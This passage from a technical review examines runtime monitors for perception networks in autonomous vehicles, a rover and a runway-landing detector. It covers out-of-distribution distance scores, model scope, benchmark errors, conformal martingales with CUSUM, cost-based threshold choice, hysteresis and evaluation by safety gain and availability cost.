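The clearest exceptions to the first premise come from the training set. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong. A training image's nearest-neighbour distance from the training data is zero, so all 127 would count as perfectly familiar under a score based on that distance.

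For an object detector, the usual exceptions are small, hidden and rare objects. A pedestrian far down the road, or one whose legs are behind a parked car, hardly changes a score averaged over the whole frame. A wheelchair user on an ordinary street may be rare enough in the training images for the detector to miss, even though the rest of the picture is familiar.

The premise still holds in these cases if it refers only to averages, because a detector with a validated recall of 90% is expected to miss one object in ten. But the average also depends on the mix of images. Suppose recall is 95% for nearby pedestrians and 60% for distant ones, and the validation images contain four nearby pedestrians for every distant one. Overall recall is then 88%. On a long straight road with equal numbers of each, it falls to 77.5%. That loss of 10.5 points is enough to count as "compromised" in the MoDALAS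 scheme, even though each individual image resembles the training data.

Guérin and colleagues therefore propose a different target for monitors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor accepts every input within the model's scope, however unusual, and rejects all others. The scope is specific to each model and changes with retraining.

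To find out how much the two targets differ, the researchers simulated a flawless OOD detector. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of foreign images: three with new classes, three with altered pictures, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool the network. With two types of network, this made 54 tests. The researchers knew where every image came from, so the simulated detector rejected all the foreign images and accepted all the others. Even so, in most of the 18 tests with new classes, it let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on altered and attacked pictures.

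The size of this gap depends on how many images of unknown classes the test contains. One of the classifiers correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, so it makes 630 errors in 10,000. If a test adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, the classifier gets all of them wrong, and the flawless detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Unknown objects are much rarer on most roads than in a benchmark, so a vehicle's result would probably be closer to 14%.

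The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Of six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, a box-based one similar to BAM caught the most classifier errors, but it was not notably better than the others at recognising foreign images. When the researchers built its boxes only from training images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

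### Strange images that cause no error

The second premise holds for many changes if they are strong enough. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. But even at the last step, it classified more than a third of the pictures correctly. A monitor that rejected every picture at the middle step would discard 5,520 correct answers to stop 4,480 wrong ones for every 10,000 pictures.

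It is also unclear at which step the pictures become OOD. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images lie outside the region reachable by averaging training images, so there is no natural boundary. One solution they discuss is to call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This is close to how MoDALAS defines "compromised", and it makes the second premise true by definition. However, developers can then identify OOD conditions only by measuring accuracy, which a distance score does not do.

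For object detectors, the effect depends heavily on how the input differs from the training data. In the tests of KGFP, bad weather hardly affected the detector's recall, while cartoons cut it severely. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also cope with many unfamiliar inputs. *OODBench* (2026) reports that 34.87% of its out-of-distribution data led such models to hallucinate.

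A classifier is always wrong about an object of an unknown class, but a detector can ignore it. Ignoring it is harmless if the object is a new type of litter bin on the pavement and dangerous if it is a deer on the road. Both objects are unfamiliar, so a distance score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### A runway detector in fog, blur and noise

A score can violate the third premise by changing with image features that do not affect the detector, such as building style or camera make. It can also miss a change that does affect the detector. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained on summer images and then has to detect people in winter clothes. The change of clothing might barely alter a score computed for the whole image.

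The landing study makes it possible to check directly how well alarms match errors. Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on images of 79 other runways. Their distance monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags an image if any of these values would be extreme among the training images. They count an error if the detector misses the runway or returns a false box. They also require an overlap of 0.7, so a slightly misplaced box counts as an error too.

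By this measure, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. (Every image shows exactly one runway, so the reported recall of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, which doesn't quite match.) The detector was wrong on 21.5% of the images the monitor flagged and 19.9% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The correlation between the monitor's alarms and the detector's errors was only about 0.02.

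The researchers then added five kinds of corruption to the images, each at three strengths. These are some of the results, in per cent of images:

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Flagged by the distance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 94.7 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 99.8 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 100 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 100 |

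The detector made more errors in each of the 15 corrupted conditions than on the ordinary images. Across the 16 conditions, the correlation between the share of images flagged and the share of errors is about 0.6, or 0.8 by rank order. These results support the second and third premises at the level of whole conditions.

The score is much less useful for judging how bad a condition is. The monitor flags nearly every image in strong fog and strong noise, but the detector is correct on 71% of the foggy images and only 18% of the noisy ones. With medium frosted blur, errors nearly double while the number of alarms hardly changes. The score also doesn't identify the worst images within a condition. The monitor accepts at least 5% of the images in eight of the corrupted conditions, and in six of those the detector does slightly worse on the accepted images than on the flagged ones.

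Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor similar to BAM, which compares the features of each returned box with those of correct detections in training. Among the ordinary images this monitor flagged, the detector was wrong on 38%, so the monitor's alarms were correct far more often than the distance monitor's. But on images with strong noise, the monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the detector often returned no box for it to examine.

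A third monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the ordinary images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

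These results apply to a score based on four simple image properties, and a score from learned features might do better. This limit can be easy to miss because papers use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by which part of the system they monitor, so they would count a Mahalanobis distance computed from the detector's own features as an out-of-model-scope method. Guérin and colleagues use the term for what a monitor should achieve, whatever its method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers an input out of scope if it does not activate the internal features on which the model normally relies, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

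### Monitoring the danger of collision directly

An error by one component does not always endanger the whole system, so another option is to monitor the safety requirement itself. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate this with a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. A small neural network pushes the cart left or right. The system is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole leans less than 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin is the smallest distance from either limit during that time:

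ρ = min over all steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

If the pole leans by at most 7 degrees and the cart moves at most 1 unit from the centre, the two distances are 5 and 1.4, so the margin is 1.4. A negative margin means the system has broken the requirement.

The researchers changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. For many settings, the movements became very unlikely given the training data, yet the margin stayed high. On average, the controller coped with changes in mass but did worse with stronger gravity and certain pole lengths. An OOD alarm would have gone off in both the harmless and the dangerous settings.

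Lin and colleagues then built a monitor for simulated cars. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, and the monitor computes the margin from the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than a buffer, which it derives from the network's recent prediction errors. A method called adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the buffer at every step t:

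δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

The target δ is 0.1, so the prediction may be too optimistic by more than the buffer in one step out of ten. When this happens, eₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With γ at 0.005, each such error lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which enlarges the buffer, and each step without an error raises δₜ by 0.0005.

This method's guarantee holds for any inputs, however unfamiliar, but only as a long-run average. With these settings, the share of errors can be as high as 20.5% after 200 steps and about 11% after 2,000. The errors can also cluster where they matter most, and the researchers saw safety drop suddenly at places such as sharp corners.

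The full monitor also retrains its prediction network on the movements it predicted badly. Its results against the prediction network alone were:

| Test | Collisions foreseen, network alone | Collisions foreseen, full monitor | Alarms that were correct, network alone | Alarms that were correct, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
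| Corridor, strong sensor noise | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Race track, up to 5 other cars | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

With missing laser beams, the adaptive buffer alone predicted only 56% of collisions, so most of the gain came from retraining. The 94% figure therefore applies to a car that has already driven for some time.

This approach cannot replace a monitor for an object detector. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact position of every obstacle. On a real road, those positions would come partly from the detector, so the calculation would omit a pedestrian the detector had missed.

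### "Unknown" test objects that the detector knows

Errors in the standard test sets make it harder to judge distance scores. According to *FindMeIfYouCan*, research on unfamiliar objects in object detection has relied on a single benchmark, introduced with the VOS method in 2022. A detector learns the classes of Pascal VOC or BDD100K, then receives photographs from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain none of those classes. The benchmark therefore counts every box the detector predicts in these photographs as an error, and a good distance score should rate every such box as unfamiliar.

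People appear in many of the photographs, although "person" is a known class. Others show dining tables, also a known class, but the annotators labelled only the cutlery and food on them. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in widely used test sets belong to known classes. If 13% of the boxes surround known objects, even a perfect score with its threshold set to accept 95% of known objects would accept about 12% of the supposedly unknown ones, and the benchmark would count all of these as misses.

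Another fault makes the results look too good. The benchmark evaluates only boxes, so it ignores any unknown object that the detector draws no box around. If a detector overlooks a camel and reports a car that isn't there, the benchmark tests only whether the score rejects the car. For a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, 59% of the OpenImages photographs produced no box at all, so published miss rates for that test describe only about 40% of its images.

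*FindMeIfYouCan* removed the known objects by hand and sorted the remaining photographs by their similarity to the training classes. A fox, for instance, is near for a detector trained on dogs. The paper found that detectors locate near objects more easily but more often mislabel them as a known class. They seldom mislabel far objects because they tend to miss them. Greater distance therefore changes the kind of error, and missing an object is usually more dangerous for a vehicle than mislabelling it.

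Tests for image classifiers have similar faults. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes unknown classes that overlap with known ones, such as "hayfield" and "hay", and known objects that appear by accident, such as aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. Known test sets also contain mistakes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, that belong to none of its classes. Every combination of classifier and OOD method they tried had a false-positive rate of at least 51% on these images at a true-positive rate of 95%. For the best supervised methods, the set was 3.8 times as hard as an earlier benchmark. This may be because the unknown images come from the same collection as the known ones, so a score can't separate them by photographic style. Earlier annotators had also mistaken these images for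 known classes, which would make them hard in any case.

*Trust Your Generator* (2024) alters CIFAR-10 pictures until the classifier fails on them. The test leaves out altered pictures that the classifier still gets right, so it cannot show how often a monitor would needlessly reject them.

### The case for keeping a distance score

Distance scores have two practical advantages. They require no examples of the detector's failures, and they can react to conditions that nobody listed beforehand. The runway monitor learned only from ordinary training images, yet it flagged every image with medium or strong defocus blur and more than 99% of those with noise of any strength. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that some researchers want systems to reject any shift in appearance because such shifts usually reduce performance significantly.

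Dario and colleagues accept the many needless rejections in fog and noise because these conditions are rare. That is reasonable for corrupted images, but the monitor also rejects 15% of ordinary images that the detector handled correctly. Developers could reduce these rejections by setting a less sensitive limit, but the monitor would then miss more of the light fog and blur.

Combining several images is a better remedy, since the score tracks conditions more closely than it tracks individual errors. Of 50 independent images, the runway monitor would flag about 10 in ordinary conditions, 20 in light fog and 47 in strong fog. The ordinary count would rarely exceed 15, so even light fog would usually stand out. On video, the system would need more than 50 frames. The developers would also have to measure recall in fog before they could use the alarm to classify performance as "degraded" or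 "compromised". Combining images would not reveal the medium frosted blur, because the monitor flags nearly the same share of those images (19.4%) as of ordinary ones (19.1%).

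## Where should the limits between states be set?

A monitor usually produces a number, such as a distance score or a predicted loss of recall. Developers choose two thresholds to turn this number into three levels. The monitor reports "little impact" below the lower threshold, "compromised" at or above the upper one, and "degraded" in between. The thresholds need not equal the 5% and 10% limits that define the levels, because those limits apply to measured loss and the monitor only estimates it. For instance, if the monitor tends to underestimate the effect of heavy dust, reporting "compromised" at a predicted loss of 8 points may be safer than at 10.

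### What each mistake costs

The right thresholds depend on the cost of each possible mistake. The costs in this table are invented, and each is the extra cost compared with reporting the true level:

| True level | Reported "little impact" | Reported "degraded" | Reported "compromised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little impact | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Degraded | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Compromised | 100 | 30 | 0 |

If the monitor reports "little impact" when the detector is compromised, the vehicle keeps its speed while the detector misses people. This mistake carries a penalty of 100. The reverse mistake makes the vehicle stop needlessly and carries a penalty of 5. A needless stop loses time and can be dangerous in traffic, but it is rarely as bad as hitting a pedestrian.

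Because some errors are so much worse than others, the most probable level is often the wrong one to report. If the monitor assigns probabilities of 90% to little impact, 7% to degraded and 3% to compromised, reporting "little impact" has an expected loss of 0.07 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.7. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.8 for "degraded" and about 4.8 for "compromised". Reporting "degraded" has the lowest expected loss, so the vehicle should slow down even though the detector is most likely fine.

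Few monitors supply reliable probabilities, so developers usually work with labelled calibration data, images for which they know the true level and which they did not use to train the monitor. They try many pairs of thresholds, add up the costs of the resulting mistakes and keep the cheapest pair. But a calibration set often contains far more bad conditions than the vehicle will meet. In the next example, also invented, the lower threshold stays fixed and the developers compare two values for the upper one:

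| Upper threshold | Mean cost, little impact | Mean cost, degraded | Mean cost, compromised | Overall, equal shares | Overall, shares of 95%, 4% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.22 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 3.04 | 0.37 |
| 10 points | 0.14 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 3.75 | 0.29 |

With equal numbers of images at each level, a limit of 8 points looks better. If the vehicle spends 95% of its time in good conditions and 1% in compromised ones, a limit of 10 points is better. The developers must therefore weight the calibration results by how often they expect each level to occur in operation.

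### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when compromised conditions are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 frames come from compromised conditions, and that the monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 compromised frames and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900, so 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

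Stopping when a monitor raises an alarm can be the right choice even if 84% of its alarms are false. Leaving "degraded" aside, the cost table favours stopping if the probability p that the detector is compromised satisfies 100p > 5(1 − p), which means p above 4.8%. If 16% of alarms are correct, p is well above this threshold. But if conditions are compromised in only 0.2% of frames, the same monitor produces 19 correct alarms for every 499 false ones. The probability after an alarm is then 3.7%, and the table favours ignoring it.

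Some conditions can realistically make up as little as 0.2% of the data. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) reports a pool of 1,000 driving frames with two night frames (0.2%) and three with glare (0.3%), too few for calibration. Neither condition necessarily compromises a detector. Selecting the 200 frames with the highest risk scores did not solve the problem, because the selection included both night frames but none with glare. Developers have to record such conditions deliberately or simulate them.

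The calculation also treats each frame as a separate decision, which no vehicle could do in practice. At 20 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every second, so the vehicle would hardly move.

A simple remedy is to require three alarms in a row, but this reduces false alarms less than it would if the monitor's errors were independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next two. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.0125%, and the monitor would still recognise 86% of compromised conditions within any given three frames.

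### Adding up evidence over several frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, combine frames using conformal anomaly detection, a method that compares the strangeness of a new input with that of known familiar ones. Each new frame gets a p-value of the kind that Hashemi and colleagues used for single images. With α as an image's strangeness score and n as the number of familiar calibration images, it is:

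pₜ = (number of calibration images with αᵢ ≥ αₜ) / n

If the new frame comes from the same population as the calibration images, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Some familiar frames therefore get small p-values by chance, but a long run of small ones is suspicious.

To detect such runs, the method multiplies a term for each of N p-values:

M(ε) = ε p₁^(ε−1) × ε p₂^(ε−1) × … × ε p_N^(ε−1)

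The number ε lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly small p-values count. With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row give a total of almost 10 million, while ten of 0.5 give about 0.03. To avoid choosing ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average M(ε) over all values from 0 to 1:

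Mₜ = ∫₀¹ M(ε) dε

When the p-values are independent and evenly spread, each term averages exactly 1, so a running total that starts at 1 has no tendency to grow. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A martingale of this kind has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, which limits false alarms. A frame stranger than every calibration image gets a p-value of 0, which makes the total infinite. The usual solution is to count the new frame along with the n calibration images, so that the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1).

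Cai and Koutsoukos obtain the N p-values in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some random variation, to make N copies of the current frame. Each copy's strangeness is its squared difference from the original. The second uses the last N frames and a network trained to place familiar images close to a central point. Each frame's strangeness is its squared distance from that point.

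The autoencoder version can still react too strongly to a single frame. In one familiar run, the total rose for a moment because the autoencoder could not rebuild a speed limit sign properly. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore add a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − δ)

The sum S starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit τ. The allowance δ keeps the sum from growing in ordinary conditions. Because M can become very large, the experiments use its logarithm. With δ at 6 and τ at 156, one of the paper's settings, a steady log M of 2 keeps the sum at 0. If log M rises to 20, the sum grows by 14 per frame and passes the limit at the twelfth frame, or after 0.6 seconds at 20 frames per second. A single frame with a log M of 50 adds only 44, and the sum returns to 0 within eleven ordinary frames.

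### How quickly the alarm comes

The main experiment simulates an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitored network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead, rather than drawing bounding boxes. The approaching car starts about 100 metres away, travelling at 90 to 100 km/h. Training covered only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In a run with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 9 metres and the approaching car crashed.

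Cai and Koutsoukos made 108 runs with familiar rain and 92 in which the rain gradually passed 20. These are some of the results:

| Version | N | False alarms (108 runs) | Missed (92 runs) | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with CUSUM | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
| The same, with a saliency map | 10 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 frames (1.17 s) |
| Distance from a central point | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
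| Distance from a central point | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

A saliency map gives more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the monitored network. This weighting delays the alarm because slightly heavier rain has little effect on the network at first. According to the paper's text, the delay is below 20 frames for every version, but the reported delays for the autoencoder with a saliency map range from 21 to 24 frames.

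A delay of 0.93 seconds corresponds to 23 to 26 metres of travel at the starting speeds. The delay may be shorter after a sudden change, because the measured delay starts when the rain passes the limit of 20, and the rain increases by at most half a unit per frame. After 18.7 frames, the rain is only 2 to 9 units above the limit.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a typical run lasts about seven seconds and the 108 runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. A true rate of about one false alarm every four minutes is compatible with seeing none in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose δ and τ by searching for settings with few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same runs, so new runs would probably give somewhat worse results.

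Another test of the method used recorded drives from a Ford dataset and a network that estimates changes in the car's heading. The training images showed motorways and bridges under cloud, and the unfamiliar images showed a sunny residential area. None of the versions raised a false alarm in 50 familiar 20-second clips, and each missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar clips. The delay was 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at seven frames per second.

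The choice of N also depends on computing time. With 20 copies, the autoencoder needed about 65 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in the braking simulation, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe their methods as fast enough for real time. With 10 copies, it took 31 milliseconds. The version that measures distance from a central point took less than 3 milliseconds at every window length.

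### Neighbouring frames are not independent

The theory behind conformal p-values assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the inputs is equally probable. Video from a drive doesn't meet this condition, because each frame looks much like the one before it, which wouldn't be true if the frames were shuffled.

The multiplication makes this a serious problem. An unusual but harmless lorry might drive ahead for half a second and give ten frames a p-value of 0.01 each. With ε at 0.5, one frame would raise the total to 5, but ten would raise it to almost 10 million. The later frames contain hardly any new evidence, so the 1% limit on false alarms no longer applies. Koutsoukos warns in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that on video the total would keep growing even for familiar frames.

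His solution is to multiply only the p-values in a short window and to assume exchangeability within it, on the argument that a scene changes so little in half a second that consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length by measuring how strongly the strangeness scores were correlated over time. The mean correlation fell below 0.1 for time scales above nine frames, so they used ten. The argument may hold for camera noise, but the lorry is in all ten frames. A low mean can also hide a strong correlation between immediate neighbours, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values are not guaranteed to be independent. The autoencoder's copies may not be independent either, because they all come from one frame.

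Using only every tenth frame would make the p-values more nearly independent, but at 20 frames per second, collecting ten p-values would take almost five seconds. The practical alternative is to treat M as a useful score without a guarantee and set its limit from hours of recorded driving.

The calibration images must be chosen with similar care. For the Ford test, the researchers shuffled the images from one drive and then divided them between training and calibration. Most calibration images therefore had close neighbours in the training set, and the monitor probably rated them as less unusual than it would rate images from a new drive. Ordinary images from another day could then get p-values that are too small. Calibrating on whole drives that were kept out of training avoids this.

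### Separate limits for entering and leaving a state

A score that hovers around a threshold can make the vehicle switch back and forth between two responses. Suppose the monitor reports "compromised" when the predicted loss is 10 points or more, and its estimates are, in order, 9.6, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.7, 10.3, 8.9 and 7.8. The reported state changes six times, and the vehicle stops and starts three times within a few seconds.

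Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using separate limits for entering and leaving a state. If the monitor enters "compromised" at 10 points but leaves it only below 8, the same estimates cause only two changes of state, at 10.2 and 7.8. The boundary between "little impact" and "degraded" needs its own pair of limits, such as 5 and 4.

The gap should be wider than the score's normal fluctuation in steady conditions, which developers can measure on recorded drives. But it should not be too wide, because vehicles in the same conditions would then be more likely to behave differently. For example, if the dust settles until the predicted loss levels off at 8.5 points, a vehicle that has already stopped will remain stopped, while one that arrives at that moment will only slow down.

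Developers can also require the score to stay below the lower limit for several seconds before the monitor moves to a better state. It makes sense to enter a worse state quickly and leave it slowly, because missing a compromised detector carries a much higher penalty in the cost table than waiting too long.

The CUSUM rule does not solve this problem by itself. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the sum typically returns to 0 after an alarm. If the vehicle resumed driving whenever the sum was below τ, it would drive in the same rain until the sum exceeded τ again. It therefore needs a separate rule for leaving the state, such as a minimum number of frames with ordinary p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos did not test recovery, because they ended each braking run at the first alarm.

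### Limits for SafeML

SafeML compares a window of inputs with the training data, but it originally came without guidance on how long the window should be or what distance should trigger an alarm. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, proposes a procedure for choosing both.

They choose the window size using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Their example is a classifier that uses simulated driving data to decide whether a driver is safe, moderate or dangerous. The test needed up to 91 samples. After applying a safety factor of 1.3, they chose 120, which takes four seconds to collect at 30 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time.

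Power analysis normally assumes independent samples, but consecutive frames are correlated, so 120 of them provide less information than 120 independent frames. If the correlation were 0.9 between neighbouring frames and faded steadily as the time between frames grew, 120 frames would give an estimate of an average only about as precise as one from six independent frames. Matching the precision of 91 independent frames would take nearly a minute.

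Farhad and colleagues first set the alarm limit to the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. They then raise the limit in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and observe how the numbers of correct and false alarms change. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the limit started at 0.087 and each step was 0.002.

The resulting limits worked reasonably well for the moderate driver and much worse for the dangerous one. The test was also easy. It counted an alarm as correct if the classifier had got all 120 samples in the window wrong, and as false if it had got 80% right. It excluded the windows in between, which would be the hardest to judge in real use. On German traffic signs, a suitable limit completely separated right from wrong classifications, but most of the wrong ones came from a class that the researchers had left out of training.

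A single limit allows only "trust" or "do not trust". In a follow-up, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replace it with a score from 0 to 1. They build calibration batches with every proportion of right and wrong classifications and fit a curve that converts a batch's distance d into its expected share of errors:

u(d) = 0 below the smallest calibration distance, a + bd + cd² within the calibrated range, and 1 above the largest

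This score suits a three-level monitor because developers can set two limits on it that have a plain meaning, such as 20% and 50% expected errors. Farhad and colleagues suggest that the limit could also depend on location, and be stricter for a pedestrian detector near a school.

They calibrated the method with artificial fog and frost, then tested it on traffic signs in batches of 50 images. They used the Cramér–von Mises distance, which adds up the squared gaps between two distribution curves, with a limit of 0.5. When the test images had the same kinds of damage as the calibration images, the method rejected nine batches, three of them wrongly, and missed two that it should have rejected. When the test images had blur instead, it missed none, but 7 of its 15 rejections were wrong.

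The graded score seems to perform much better than the older yes-or-no method. At a limit of 0.4, the graded score with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. The older method, with a newly tuned threshold, rejected none and missed 104. These figures imply 138 bad batches in the first test and 104 in the second, so the two tests cannot have been identical. Farhad and colleagues say that the graded method needs adapting for object recognition, where a result is not simply right or wrong. For an object detector, developers could fit the curve to the loss of recall in each batch.

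### Measuring what a monitor changes

Catching many errors does not necessarily make a vehicle safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare what happens with and without the monitor. They give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures progress on the task, and define three averages over the test cases:

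- Safety gain = mean of (S with the monitor − S without it)
- Residual hazard = mean of (S with a perfect detector − S with the monitor)
- Availability cost = mean of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. In the example with 10,000 frames, suppose accepting a compromised frame loses one safety point and rejecting a good frame loses one mission point. The safety gain is then 0.0095 per frame, the residual hazard 0.0005 and the availability cost 0.0495. By this count, the monitor removes 95% of the hazard and gives up 5% of the mission.

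The result can change completely with the choice of scores. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a YOLOv5 detector and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a box appeared implausibly between two frames. They evaluated the same monitor twice:

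| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor deals with three quarters of the hazard when counted by frame, with little downside, but it prevents only half of the accidents and takes away 80% of the driving time. Accidents happened in 15% of the runs, so half means about four out of eight.

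False alarms reduce driving time so much because the first alarm ends the run. If each frame independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a car would drive for an average of only about 19 of the 220 frames in a run. The accident figures may also overstate how well the monitor prevents accidents, since the simulated car stops instantly.

A needless rejection can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that must find a place for an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects a good place and the drone finds no other, it opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. In some cases the monitor reduced safety overall. A penalty table for such a system would need to weight false alarms much more heavily.

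These definitions cover monitors with two outputs, but they extend easily to three levels. The developers would simulate the response to each level, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping, and score the outcome. They could then choose the thresholds that best balance safety gain and availability cost over whole journeys.

### Trading coverage for lower risk

Accident simulations take a lot of work, so many developers will start by comparing risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error among the accepted outputs. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the monitor works, lowers risk too. In the example with 10,000 frames, the monitor accepts 9,410, of which five are from compromised conditions. Coverage is therefore 94.1%, and the share of compromised frames falls from 1% of all frames to 0.05% of accepted frames. Rejecting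 frames at random would leave it at about 1%.

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) connects this trade-off to safety requirements. Its example is a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Henriksson measures risk as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, and uses a distance score to decide which pixels to accept. The risk is about 0.12 when the monitor accepts every pixel, and rejecting roughly a quarter of them halves it. The monitor must reject 38% of the pixels to reduce the risk to 0.05.

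If a safety analysis requires an overlap of at least 95% and a coverage of at least 50%, at least one threshold satisfies both. These figures come from the network's training images, so the monitor would probably have to reject a larger share of new images to keep the same risk.

Stricter limits do not always reduce risk. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that stricter distance limits can reduce risk on four driving datasets, but that performance varies drastically with differences between the datasets. It also finds that a dataset can be recognisably unfamiliar as a whole while single images remain hard to judge. In some of Henriksson's experiments, risk rose as the monitor rejected more, which he attributes to unfamiliar scenes and to networks that had fitted their training data too closely.

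A risk-coverage curve can also show that no threshold is good enough. In Henriksson's example, the overlap stays below 98% however many pixels the monitor rejects. The developers then have to improve the network, narrow the operational design domain or revise the requirement.

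## What should the system do in each state?

A response to a failing detector should remove more danger than it creates. The MoDALAS rover slows down when its detector is degraded and halts when it is compromised. That suits a small rover on a construction site, but a car that halts in a motorway lane may put its passengers in more danger, and an aircraft cannot halt. Other designs therefore move the vehicle to a safer place, call a person, or change how the system perceives its surroundings so it can keep going.

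### The rover's goals and tactics

Langford and colleagues built MoDALAS into the software of a 1.1-metre-long rover with stereo cameras and an optional laser scanner. They use a goal model, written in a notation called KAOS, to describe what the rover should do. The model is a tree that divides the broad goal of moving around safely into smaller goals and finally into requirements that software can check, such as a minimum distance from objects. It also contains "obstacles". An obstacle in KAOS is any event that threatens a goal, and need not be a physical object.

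The rover's model has one obstacle for each bad level, and each obstacle comes with a goal that resolves it. For "degraded", the goal is to reduce speed and keep a larger distance from objects. For "compromised", it is to carry out a fail-safe procedure, such as halting. In effect, the model contains two rules:

- The detector is not degraded, or the rover is in its cautious mode.
- The detector is not compromised, or the rover has halted.

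If the predicted level changes to "degraded" while the rover is travelling at normal speed, the rule about the cautious mode is no longer met and the software has to act.

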